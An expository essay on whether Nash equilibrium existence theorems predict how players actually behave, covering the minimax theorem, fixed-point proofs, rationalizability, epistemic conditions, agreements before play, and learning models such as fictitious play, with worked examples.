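# Whether equilibrium existence results predict outcomes in strategic games

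## What an equilibrium existence theorem proves

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do, such as poker or a price war between two airlines. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. An existence theorem proves that every game in some class has at least one equilibrium. The American mathematician John Nash proved the most famous one in 1950, for all games with finitely many players and actions. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) attribute much of the concept's influence to that universality, which let economists designing a market reason about its equilibrium, knowing that one existed.

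The theorem does not imply that the players will play the equilibrium, though it is easy to make that inference. The way the proof works explains why the inference fails.

### Games, best replies and equilibria

A finite game, as Nash defined it in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), consists of players who each have a finite list of pure strategies and a payoff function, which assigns a number to every combination of the players' choices. The number represents how much the player wants that outcome, all things considered. The format also covers games with more than one move, because a strategy can be a complete plan, chosen before play begins, for every situation that might come up. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) describes how von Neumann fitted even chess into this format.

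Two very small games are enough for most of what follows. In matching pennies, Row and Column each lay down a coin. If the faces match, Row wins Column's coin; if they differ, Column wins Row's. (Row's payoff comes first in each cell.)

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

This is a zero-sum game, since one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The second is a coordination game in which two drivers meet on a narrow road, and it matters only that both keep to the same side.

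| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row: right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others are doing. At an equilibrium, everyone is playing a best reply to everyone else. The drivers have two such combinations, both left and both right. Each is a strict equilibrium, which means that a player who deviates alone does worse rather than equally well. An approximate equilibrium is a looser notion, which requires only that no player can gain more than some small amount ε by deviating. Measured play and computer calculations rarely match an equilibrium exactly, so in practice researchers often use the looser notion.

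An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. In *Game Theory*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Manea (2016) gives an example in which Coke and Pepsi each earn $5 billion a year if neither advertises and $3 billion if both do. If only one advertises, it earns $6 billion and its rival earns $2 billion. Each company earns more by advertising whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both advertise, and each earns $2 billion a year less than if neither did.

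Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every cell the losing player would have done better by turning the coin over. It does have one if players can randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and players then compare average payoffs. Suppose Column shows heads with probability q. Row earns 2q − 1 on average from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, so Row should play heads if q is above one half and tails if it is below. If q is one half, heads and tails give Row the same average payoff, and every mixture of them is a best reply. The same holds for Column with the signs reversed. The only equilibrium is therefore for each player to show heads with probability one half.

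In this equilibrium, Row has no reason to toss fairly, because anything Row does against a fair Column earns zero. Row's probabilities have to be half and half only because Column would otherwise want to change strategy. As Manea points out, a player who mixes in any equilibrium must be indifferent among all the actions in the mixture, so such an equilibrium is never strict. The drivers' game also has a mixed equilibrium. If each driver picks a side by a fair coin toss, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and each earns one half on average, which is worse than either of the sensible conventions.

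### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann proved the first general existence theorem, for two-player zero-sum games, in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlour games", 1928). He started from how much Row can be sure of winning whatever Column does, and how low Column can be sure of keeping Row's winnings. In matching pennies with pure strategies, Row can be sure of only −1, and Column can be sure of keeping Row's winnings only to +1. Because these two numbers differ, each player's choice depends on guessing the other's.

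Mixing closes it. By tossing fairly Row secures an average of zero against any opponent, and Column can hold Row to zero in the same way. Von Neumann proved that this always happens. In every finite two-player zero-sum game there are mixed strategies for which the most that one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold that player:

max over Row's strategies of (min over Column's) = min over Column's strategies of (max over Row's).

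A pair of strategies that achieves this is a saddle point, and in a zero-sum game the saddle points are the equilibria.

In Kjeldsen's account, von Neumann's 1928 paper offered a prediction as well as a guarantee. Von Neumann described two players pulling the payoff in opposite directions, asked "What will happen?", and took a saddle point, where one exists, to be what they will choose. So existence results have been used for prediction since the first theorem. This use has some justification in zero-sum games. A saddle-point strategy keeps its guarantee however the opponent plays, so a player can adopt it without forecasting anything. Having several equilibria isn't a problem either, because, as Nash noted in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), all equilibria of a zero-sum game give the players the same payoffs, and any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with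 any equilibrium strategy of the other.

Neither advantage carries over to games outside that class. Keeping left is an equilibrium strategy for a driver, but it guarantees only zero, which is what it earns against someone who keeps right. If Row plays its strategy from one equilibrium and Column plays its strategy from the other, they collide. Nash called games of this kind unsolvable, and the 1951 paper includes a harsher version of the drivers' game in which each player loses 10 if their choices don't match.

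### Nash's theorem and the fixed-point argument

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies, even if the game has more than two players or their interests are not opposed. His 1950 proof is about a page long and uses a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941 about fixed points, which are points that a map sends to themselves.

In the matching pennies example, let p be the probability that Row shows heads and q the probability that Column does. Each pair of strategies is then a point (p, q) in a square. We can define a map that sends each point to Row's best replies to q, paired with Column's best replies to p. At most points each player has only one best reply, but an indifferent player has a whole range of them, so the map sends points to sets. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that, under certain conditions, such a map sends at least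 one point to a set that contains it.

- The space must be non-empty, closed and bounded, and convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The square qualifies. Without mixed strategies there would only be its four corners, with nothing between them, and the argument would fail at once.
- Each point must have at least one best reply, and its set of best replies must be convex. A best reply exists because a continuous payoff reaches a maximum on a closed and bounded set. The set is convex because average payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities: if two strategies are both best, so is any mixture of them.
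- The map's graph must be closed. If a sequence of points approaches a limit, and best replies to those points approach a limit too, then the second limit has to be a best reply to the first. This follows from the continuity of the payoffs.

The same argument works with more than two players or actions, except that the square becomes a shape in more dimensions. So there is always a point that belongs to the set of best replies to itself. That point is an equilibrium, because each player's strategy is a best reply to the others. In matching pennies, it is the centre of the square. Row's best reply jumps from tails to heads as q passes one half, Column's jumps from heads to tails as p passes one half, and the two graphs cross where both players are indifferent.

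Nash's 1951 paper has a second proof, with an ordinary map that sends each point to a single point. For each action, compute its gain: how much more the player would earn by switching to that action entirely, or zero if the switch would not pay. Then adjust the player's probabilities by the rule

new probability = (old probability + gain of that action) ÷ (1 + sum of all the player's gains).

The rule is continuous, so by L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is older and simpler than Kakutani's, it has a fixed point, meaning a point it leaves unchanged. This point is an equilibrium. Among the actions a player is using, at least one earns no more than the player's average, so its gain is zero. If any other action had a positive gain, the division would shrink the first action's probability. Probabilities don't change at a fixed point, so every gain must be zero, and no player can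 do better by switching.

### A fixed point that repels

Nash's second map resembles a description of people learning. Players shift probability towards strategies that would have given them a higher payoff, and they stop when no strategy would. Brouwer's theorem proves that the map has a fixed point, but not that players who keep applying the rule will reach it.

The simplest example is one-dimensional. On the numbers from 0 to 1, let f(x) = 1.5 − 2x, with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. This map is continuous, and its fixed point is ½. Starting from 0.51, repeated application gives 0.48, 0.54, 0.42, 0.66, 0.18, and then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Until the cutoff applies, each step doubles the distance from ½ and switches to the other side. The sequence therefore converges to ½ only if it starts there.

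Nash's own map behaves much the same way in matching pennies. Let x and y be the small amounts by which Row's and Column's probabilities of heads exceed one half. One step takes (x, y) to approximately (x + y, y − x). This roughly doubles the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², so the distance grows by a factor of about 1.4 while the point turns by an eighth of a circle. From heads probabilities of (0.51, 0.51), eight steps lead to roughly (0.58, 0.60), about nine times as far from the equilibrium. The growth eventually stops, and Hofbauer reports in *Game Dynamics* that play converges to a cycle of eight points around the equilibrium. Smaller adjustments shrink the loop without removing it, and the equilibrium attracts play only in the idealised limit where adjustment is continuous.

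Strangely, every player is improving at every step. Barakat (2025), in *Introduction to Normal-Form Games and Nash Equilibria*, proves that under Nash's rule a player's new strategy earns strictly more than the old one whenever any gain is available, as long as the other players keep their strategies fixed. But the others change theirs too, so each player improves against the other's previous strategy, and the two changes together move both players outwards.

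The dynamics depend on the game as much as on the rule. *Dynamics of the Nash Map* (Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2007) sorts two-player, two-action games into three types by how this map behaves in them. *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games* (Kitchens, 2008) calls the dynamics trivial in one type, where some action is best whatever the other player does, as in the advertising game. Matching pennies belongs to a second type, and the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, belongs to the third. The same theorem and proof establish that all three types have equilibria.

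### Continuous choices, and a game with no equilibrium

Firms that set prices or output levels, and governments that set budgets, choose from a continuum of options. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended Nash's result to such games. If each player's set of strategies is compact (for a set of numbers, closed and bounded) and the payoffs are continuous, an equilibrium in mixed strategies exists. The proof adapts the earlier one to an infinite-dimensional space, because a mixed strategy is now a probability distribution over a continuum rather than a finite list of probabilities.

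A mixed equilibrium of that sort can be implausible, since it may require a firm to draw its price at random from a continuous distribution. An equilibrium in pure strategies is guaranteed if the strategy sets are also convex and each payoff is quasi-concave in the player's own strategy, meaning that if two strategies each earn at least a given amount, so does every strategy between them. Quasi-concavity rules out payoffs with two separate peaks, where a best reply could jump from one peak to the other and skip the point where an equilibrium would have been. Kjeldsen shows that von Neumann's 1928 proof already relied on a condition of this form.

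In Manea's version of the game where two firms choose how much to produce, production is free and the price is 1 minus total output. Each firm's profit is its output times that price, which gives a curve with a single peak. The best reply to a rival's output q is (1 − q)/2, and in equilibrium each firm produces one third. Repeated best replies converge to this equilibrium. Starting from zero, the outputs are ½, ¼, ⅜, 5/16 and so on, and each step halves the distance to one third. In matching pennies, repeated best replies cycle endlessly through the four cells of the table. The existence theorems apply to both games, whether or not repeated best replies converge.

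A game that fails the theorem's conditions may have no equilibrium. Rasmusen (2005), a textbook chapter, gives four reasons this can happen, including an unbounded strategy set. In the classic example, two players, Row and Column, each name a whole number, and the higher number wins 1 from the lower, with no transfer on a tie. No pure equilibrium exists, because a player who hasn't won could have won by naming a larger number. Mixed strategies don't help either. Whatever distribution Column uses, Row can name a number so large that Column almost never reaches it, so Row can secure an average payoff as close to 1 as Row likes. Row would therefore have to earn 1 at an equilibrium, and so would Column by the same argument, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. If the numbers have any upper limit, it is a strict equilibrium for both players to name that limit.

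### What the theorem leaves open

Every finite game has a combination of strategies at which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Using this result to predict what will happen requires answers to four further questions.

The proofs do not show how players reach an equilibrium. They involve no time and no players who think or adjust, and the maps in them are used only to show that an equilibrium point exists. In his 1950 doctoral thesis, Nash offered two separate explanations of how equilibrium might arise, one in which players reason their way to it and one in which populations learn from experience, but neither is part of the theorem.

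Players may not stay at an equilibrium after a small disturbance. Nash's 1951 paper contains a game in which each player earns 1 if both choose their first actions and nothing otherwise. Both choosing their second actions is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone still gets nothing. But if there is any chance that the other player will choose the first action, the first action becomes strictly better. Nash listed this equilibrium as "an example of instability."

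When a game has several equilibria, the theorem does not determine which one the players will reach. The drivers' game has three. Another of Nash's examples has two pure equilibria, one with payoffs of 1 and 2 to the players and the other with payoffs of 2 and 1. Nash gave no mathematical reason to expect one over the other, only a remark that "empirical tests" showed a tendency towards the first.

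An existence theorem doesn't establish how long players will take to reach an equilibrium. Computer scientists have good evidence that no fast general method for finding one exists, even with two players. The game may end before the players reach an equilibrium, even if they would get there eventually, which Biggar and colleagues describe as the usual defence among economists.

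## The view that rational players will reason their way to an equilibrium

Nash argued for this view in a few lines near the end of his 1950 thesis. He considered people who play a game only once, are all rational and know its full structure, and asked what a "rational" prediction of their behaviour would be. He required that the prediction be unique, that the players be able to deduce it for themselves, and that a player who has deduced it have no reason to act against it. Only an equilibrium can meet the last condition, because under any other prediction at least one player would gain by deviating from it. The interpretation became standard, although according to Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, Nash called it "rationalistic and idealizing" and never published the passage.

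### A prediction that everyone knows

Suppose a respected textbook predicts that in matching pennies both players will show heads. The column player, who wins when the coins differ, reads this and shows tails. A prediction that either player will favour one side of the coin fails in the same way. Only the equilibrium prediction, that each player shows heads with probability one half, gives neither reader a reason to depart from it. Eric van Damme, who took part in the seminar by Kuhn and colleagues, concluded that a theory of rational behaviour has to prescribe an equilibrium, because otherwise it is "self-destroying".

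In *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) argue that if a game already has an established way to play, rational players who know about it will go along with it only if it is an equilibrium. This holds wherever the established way comes from, such as advisers who all give the same advice, a discussion before the game, or players with the same information forming the same expectations. They do not claim that players can deduce everything from the rules.

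On this view, existence matters a great deal because no theory of rational play could cover a game without an equilibrium. Any prediction about such a game would fail once the players learned of it. One example is the game in which each player names any number and the higher number wins, which has no equilibrium because there is no highest number to name. Nash's theorem proves that every finite game has an equilibrium, provided that predictions can be in probabilities.

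But the argument shows only that if there is one prediction all the players can work out, it is an equilibrium. Nash assumed that there is a unique prediction rather than proving it. For the two drivers on the narrow road, "both keep left" and "both keep right" are equilibria, and so is each driver tossing a coin to choose a side.

### Zero-sum games as the best case

In zero-sum games the view can do with much weaker assumptions. In the game below, Column pays Row the number in the cell.

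| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: top | 4 | 1 |
| Row: bottom | 2 | 3 |

With pure strategies, Row can be sure of only 2, by choosing bottom, and Column can be sure of paying no more than 3, by choosing right. Now suppose Row chooses top with probability p. Row's average is 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p if Column chooses left, and p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p if Column chooses right. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at p = ¼, where both are 2.5. So Row's maximin strategy, the one with the best guarantee, is top a quarter of the time and bottom otherwise. By the same calculation, Column's best guarantee comes from choosing left half the time. Column then pays 2.5 on average whatever Row does, so the value of the game is 2.5.

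Row can secure this payoff without knowing whether Column is rational or what Column expects. That is a good reason for Row to be content with the equilibrium strategy, but it doesn't compel Row to play it. If Row has noticed that Column nearly always chooses left, Row can earn almost 4 by choosing top, but risks earning 1 if Column notices and switches.

The guarantee also explains why having several equilibria does no harm in a zero-sum game. If Row plays its strategy from one equilibrium and Column plays its strategy from another, Row's strategy secures at least the value of the game and Column's strategy holds Row to at most that value, whatever the other player does. Row therefore gets exactly the value, and neither player can do better by switching, so this pair of strategies is also an equilibrium. Nash called this property interchangeability. It makes the uniqueness that his thesis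 had to assume unnecessary in these games, because players who have never communicated can each choose any equilibrium strategy and still reach an equilibrium.

Outside zero-sum games, choosing the strategy with the best guarantee can be poor advice. In the harsher version of the drivers' game, where both drivers earn 1 if they match and lose 10 if they don't, that strategy is a fair coin toss, which has an average payoff of −4.5.

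A game that Hillas and Kohlberg use as an illustration has an odder feature.

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: top | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the game's only equilibrium, Row chooses top half the time, Column chooses left a third of the time, and Row earns ⅔ on average. But Row can guarantee ⅔ by choosing top only a third of the time, which is the maximin strategy. The equilibrium mixture earns 1 if Column chooses left and only ½ if Column chooses right, so in equilibrium Row takes a risk without earning more on average. A cautious Row therefore has good reason to prefer the maximin strategy. However, if Column expected Row to play it, Column would always choose left, and Row would then want to choose top every time, so the prediction would fail if it were made public. In a zero-sum game, the strategy a player would sensibly be advised to use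 is also one that can be predicted consistently. Here the two strategies differ, and it isn't obvious that rational people would play the predicted one.

### What the players would have to know

For games in general, then, the view depends on what players know about each other. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out how much knowledge is enough. They use a few terms in a precise sense:

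- A player is rational if their action maximises their expected payoff given their beliefs.
- A player's conjecture is the probability distribution that the player assigns to the others' actions.
- To know something is to assign it probability 1.
- Something is mutual knowledge if every player knows it. It is common knowledge if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

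On this approach, each player chooses a definite action without randomizing, and a player's mixed strategy describes the other players' uncertainty about that choice.

Aumann and Brandenburger start from a near-tautology. If each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others are choosing, then the choices form an equilibrium. Their theorem for two players assumes knowledge of beliefs instead of actions. If the payoff functions, the players' rationality and their conjectures are all mutual knowledge, then the conjectures form an equilibrium. Suppose Column thinks Row might choose some action. Column knows Row's payoffs, knows that Row is rational and knows what Row expects, so this action must be a best reply to what Row expects. The same is true with the roles reversed, so the two conjectures are best replies to each other. Equilibrium between two players therefore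 doesn't require common knowledge, although many economists, including Aumann and Brandenburger, had earlier written as if it did.

With three or more players, the conditions are stronger. The players must have a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. This prior must give positive probability to a situation in which the payoff functions and the players' rationality are mutual knowledge and the conjectures are common knowledge. Then all the other players hold the same conjecture about any given player, and these shared conjectures form an equilibrium.

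Mutual knowledge of the conjectures is no longer enough, as an example from Aumann and Brandenburger shows. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if their coins match and nothing if they don't. In equilibrium the coins are independent, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt should decline it. But in the example, Matt's information makes a match three times as likely as a mismatch, so the bet is worth 2.25 and he takes it. Everyone still thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. The players have a common prior, their rationality is common knowledge, and each of them knows the others' conjectures, yet those conjectures don't form an equilibrium.

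Even where the conditions hold, the theorem establishes an equilibrium in the players' expectations, not in their actions. For example, it applies fully to two people playing matching pennies who each think the other is equally likely to show heads or tails. Whatever they show, one of them will lose and would have won by showing the other side of the coin.

### How players could know each other's expectations

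The argument depends most on the assumption that the players know each other's conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger say that this might happen in several ways, and illustrate one with a story, though they don't want to make too much of it. A woman buying a car knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows what the statistics are, so she knows what he expects of her. The story is plausible enough, but her knowledge comes from records of past sales, not from reasoning about the game.

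The theorem also isn't meant to explain where such knowledge comes from. Aumann and Brandenburger describe their framework as a language for recording what players do and believe, without explaining why. They also point out that, for any equilibrium of any game, one can construct beliefs that satisfy the conditions. So the conditions can hold whether two drivers expect each other to drive on the left or on the right. If the drivers know each other's expectations, they will not collide, but those expectations have to come from some other source.

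One candidate is the idea, associated with the economist John Harsanyi, that people with the same information should form the same beliefs. Each player could then infer the other's expectations from their own. But if the two drivers know only the payoffs, left and right look alike to them, and the only belief that treats the two sides alike is that the other driver is equally likely to choose either. That belief corresponds to an equilibrium, but one in which the drivers fail to match half the time.

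Real drivers do better because they share a custom. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, makes the same point with Thomas Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Natives go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building, so two natives generally find each other, as do two tourists. When a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, neither has an obvious place to go. Bernheim concludes that such questions belong to psychology, not to rationality. Players who face each other repeatedly might instead learn what to expect, as Bayesian models of learning assume, but then they get their expectations from experience and use reasoning only to act on them.

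### What rationality alone implies

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what remains if one drops the assumption that players know each other's conjectures. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, describe the resulting concept, rationalizability, as the consequence of common knowledge of the game's structure and the players' rationality, "and nothing more". A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the opponent's actions, where those actions are themselves best replies to some belief about the player, and so on without end. Every equilibrium strategy is rationalizable, but often many rationalizable strategies are not equilibrium strategies.

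Common belief in rationality rules out no action in matching pennies. Row can justify heads by expecting Column to show heads. Column would show heads if Column expected Row to show tails, Row would show tails if Row expected Column to show tails, and Column would show tails if Column expected Row to show heads. This reasoning returns to where it started, and it justifies all four actions as best replies. In the drivers' game, each side of the road is a best reply to expecting the other driver to choose the same side, so two rational drivers can crash even though each has a sound argument for the side they chose.

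A player need not hold such beliefs by mistake. Bernheim describes a game with a single equilibrium, in which each player has four actions and earns 3 at the equilibrium. Two of each player's other actions form a loop like the one in matching pennies. If the players stick to those and are equally good at outguessing each other, they average 3.5 each. Two players who are confident in their ability to outguess each other would therefore both prefer to rule out the equilibrium and play these actions instead.

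In other games common knowledge of rationality is enough to single out one outcome. An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the opponent does, and a rational player never chooses it. As Asheim and Dufwenberg note, the Bernheim–Pearce assumption implies that players choose strategies that survive repeated elimination of such actions. With two players, the survivors are exactly the rationalizable strategies. Consider this game:

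| | Column: left | Column: middle | Column: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: top | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row: bottom | 1, 3 | 1, 0 | 4, 2 |

1. Left earns Column more than right in both rows (1 against 0, and 3 against 2), so a rational Column never chooses right.
2. With right gone, top earns Row more than bottom in both remaining columns. A Row who knows that Column is rational chooses top.
3. Against top, Column earns 2 from middle and 1 from left. A Column who knows all this chooses middle.

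The outcome is top and middle, the game's only equilibrium, and the players reach it without knowing each other's conjectures. But each step requires one more layer of knowledge, and the second step is fragile. If Row thinks Column has more than a one-in-five chance of playing right by mistake, and otherwise expects middle, bottom is the better choice. Laboratory subjects often play in ways that justify this kind of doubt.

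Suppose firms choose how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus total output. If there are two firms, they can reason their way to the equilibrium. Neither should produce more than ½, the monopoly output. A firm's best reply to a rival's output q is (1 − q)/2, so if the rival produces between 0 and ½, the best reply lies between ¼ and ½. If the rival stays in that range, the best reply lies between ¼ and ⅜. Each round of reasoning halves the range, and only the equilibrium output of ⅓ remains in every round. With three firms, the range never shrinks from 0 to ½, because two rivals who each produce between 0 and ½ together produce between 0 and 1, and the best reply to that can be anything from 0 to ½. The market still has one equilibrium, in which each firm produces ¼, but Bernheim shows that with three or more firms every output up to the monopoly level is rationalizable.

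Bernheim proved that, in typical games of a broad class with continuous choices, equilibrium strategies are the only rationalizable ones only if the equilibrium is unique and repeated best replies converge to it from every starting point. In those games, players can therefore identify the equilibrium by reasoning alone only where a crude process of adjustment would also lead them to it. This is a much narrower set of games than the existence theorems cover.

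Rationalizability is also a weak predictor in some games because it permits too many choices. In a game that Bernheim credits to Mark Machina, two people each name a positive whole number and the lower number wins. The only sensible choice is 1, which can never lose. Yet 50 is rationalizable because it is a best reply to 51, which is a best reply to 52, and so on. Bernheim accepted that some further assumption about plausible beliefs is necessary, and treated equilibrium as one such assumption, to be judged case by case.

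The conditions for rationalizability and for equilibrium differ in how precisely players know each other's beliefs. Zambrano (2007), in *Epistemic conditions for rationalizability*, proves that players choose rationalizable actions if they all know the payoffs, know that everyone is rational, and know which actions each player regards as possible for the others. If there are two players and they also know the exact probabilities each assigns to the other's actions, their conjectures form an equilibrium. Zambrano admits that even the weaker assumption about what players know of each other's beliefs is hard to justify.

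### Whether an agreement enforces itself

Players might reach an equilibrium by talking before they play. If they agree on one, each expects the other to keep to it and does best to keep to it too, whereas any other agreement gives at least one player a reason to break it. Bernheim thought a breach of an equilibrium agreement was possible but improbable. He also noted that the negotiation is presumably a game itself, so relying on it may assume what it is meant to explain.

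Robert Aumann argued in 1990, in a paper titled *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, that the agreement may change nothing. The argument applies to games like this one:

| | Column: risky | Column: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Row: risky | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Row: safe | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The game has two strict equilibria, one where both players choose risky and one where both choose safe, and both players prefer the first. But risky is the better choice for Row only if Row is more than ⅞ sure that Column will choose it too. Suppose they talk and agree on risky. If Column intends to keep the agreement, Column wants Row to choose risky, because Column then gets 9 instead of 0. If Column intends to play safe, Column still wants Row to choose risky, because Column then gets 8 instead of 7. Column would have agreed in either case, so Row learns nothing about Column's intentions and should still play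 safe if that was Row's choice before they talked.

One reply is that Aumann's argument depends on the payoffs. It works only where even a player who means to break the agreement benefits when the other keeps it. Hillas and Kohlberg give a similar game in which a player who chooses safe earns 7 if the other chooses risky and 8 if the other chooses safe. A player who intends to play safe then wants the other to play safe too, and so has no motive to propose risky. A proposal to play risky is therefore evidence that the proposer intends to play it.

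Another reply is that, even if the payoffs in the table are right, a player's only reason to break the agreement is fear that the other will break it. If Column expects Row to believe the promise, Column expects Row to choose risky, and does best to choose risky too, for 9 rather than 8.

The reply is correct but incomplete. A doubt of slightly more than one in eight is enough to justify that fear, and the doubt can reinforce itself, since Row may play safe merely because Column might expect Row to. Playing safe remains rationalizable however much the players talk. Whether two people who have agreed on an equilibrium will play it depends on how much people like them usually trust such agreements, which they can't deduce from the payoffs.

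## The view that players will learn their way to an equilibrium

In the second account of equilibrium in Nash's thesis, which he called the mass-action interpretation, players learn from experience, just as drivers learn which side of the road to expect others on. They do not need to know the whole game or go through "any complex reasoning processes". They only need to notice how well each of their own actions does. Jörgen Weibull, who presented the idea at the 1994 seminar by Kuhn and colleagues, said it had been largely unknown until recently. Since then, most economists have come to prefer some version of it to the idea that players reason their way to an equilibrium.

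### Populations that accumulate experience

Nash imagined a large population for each role in the game, such as one of buyers and one of sellers. The game is played repeatedly, each time by one randomly chosen member of each population. He assumed that a stable fraction of each population uses each action. These fractions have the same form as a mixed strategy, and an action earns the same average payoff against them as against that mixed strategy. With enough experience, people learn these averages and use only the actions that earn the most. Every action in use is then a best reply to what the other populations do, so the fractions form an equilibrium.

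Mixed strategies have a more natural meaning when players are drawn from populations. In matching pennies, no individual has to randomize, because the equilibrium only requires that half of each population habitually show heads and the other half tails.

However, Nash assumed that the fractions are stable, so his argument shows only that if play settles down, it settles at an equilibrium. Weibull showed that even this depends on how people change their behaviour. If they sometimes try better actions that nobody is using, any state in which the fractions stop changing is an equilibrium. If they only copy each other, a population in which everyone does the same thing will keep doing it, even when another action would be better, because nobody is using that action for others to copy. But if every action is in use at the start and copying leads play to converge, it converges to an equilibrium.

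### The modern case for learning

Mailath (1997), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium*, compared the usual justifications for equilibrium, including agreements before play and predictions that everyone knows, and judged learning the least problematic. He concluded that "in a range of settings" people do eventually play an equilibrium. He argued that if behaviour settles, it should settle on an equilibrium. Otherwise someone would have a better action available in an unchanging environment and should eventually discover it, provided they could think of it.

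One of Mailath's examples is a population of traders who meet in pairs to divide a gain of 4. Two cautious traders split it equally. A bold trader gets 3 from a cautious one, who gets 1, and two bold traders fail to agree and get nothing. If a fraction b of the population is bold, a bold trader earns 3(1 − b) on average and a cautious one earns 2 − b, which are equal when b is one half. Whichever type makes up less than half the population earns more and spreads. As long as both types exist at the start, the population moves to half bold and half cautious, which is the mixed equilibrium. The traders do not work any of this out. Under the replicator dynamic, the standard model of such a process, an action's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

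In *Whither Game Theory*, Fudenberg and Levine (2016) use rush-hour traffic to argue that players can learn their way to an equilibrium. In equilibrium, no commuter can save time by taking another route. Commuters could not find this equilibrium by working out what millions of other rational commuters will do, but each can learn by trying the side streets for a week. Traffic engineers routinely assume that the result is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine add that first choices in laboratory games usually don't resemble an equilibrium, but play in many games moves towards one as subjects repeat the game and see the results.

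Fudenberg and Levine also describe how a false belief can keep learners choosing a worse action. In their simplified account of American monetary policy in the 1960s, the central bank's payoff is 2 for low unemployment plus 1 for low inflation. The bank believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment, so it chooses high inflation and gets 2 instead of the 1 it expects from the alternative. Low inflation would in fact have given it 3, but the bank never tries it, so nothing it observes contradicts its belief. Fudenberg and Levine call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players' beliefs fit everything they see but may be wrong about what they don't see. Mailath's argument holds only if people experiment or have some other way to find out what their unused actions would earn.

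### Fictitious play in zero-sum games

The oldest formal model of learning in games is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950 as a way to compute equilibria. In each round, each player chooses a best reply to the observed frequencies of the opponent's past actions. This makes sense if the opponent draws actions from a fixed distribution, but an opponent who is also learning doesn't do that.

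In matching pennies, suppose that both players start with heads and that a player who is indifferent chooses heads. Row, who wants the coins to match, stays with heads, and Column switches to tails. After two more rounds, Column has shown more tails than heads, so Row switches to tails too. Three rounds later, Column returns to heads. The players keep cycling through the four cells of the table, staying one round longer in each cell than in the one before, so each stay makes up a smaller share of all the rounds played. Row has shown heads 39% of the time after 36 rounds and 49% after 5,050. Time-average play, the mean of all strategies used so far, converges to the equilibrium, although current play never stops cycling.

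Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play converges to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. She scores each of Row's actions by the total it would have earned against Column's choices so far, and each of Column's actions by the total Column would have lost by playing it against Row's choices. Divided by the number of rounds, Row's highest score is never below the value of the game and Column's lowest is never above it. So it is enough to prove that the gap between these two scores grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

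Robinson argued by induction on the size of the game, dividing time into long blocks of T rounds.

- If every action was a best reply at some point during a block, the scores must be close together when it ends, because no score can have moved far since its action was best. The gap is then at most 4aT, where a is the largest payoff in the table, however long the players have been playing.
- If some action was never a best reply during a block, it had no effect on play, so the players were in effect playing a smaller game. By the induction hypothesis, the gap grows by only a small fraction of T during such a block.

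The total gap is therefore at most a constant plus a small fraction of the number of rounds. The same argument works for any fraction, however small, so the gap per round shrinks to zero.

How fast the gap shrinks was an open question for decades. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that after t rounds the gap per round is at most proportional to 1/√t, as it is in matching pennies. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found far slower cases, but only by breaking ties between best replies in the least helpful way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with ten actions per player and no ties after the first round, in which the rate is 1/∛t. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that the rate can be arbitrarily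 slow in larger games. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they built a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as t to the power −1/k. With 76 actions per player, k is 8, so reducing the gap to a tenth takes a hundred million times as many rounds.

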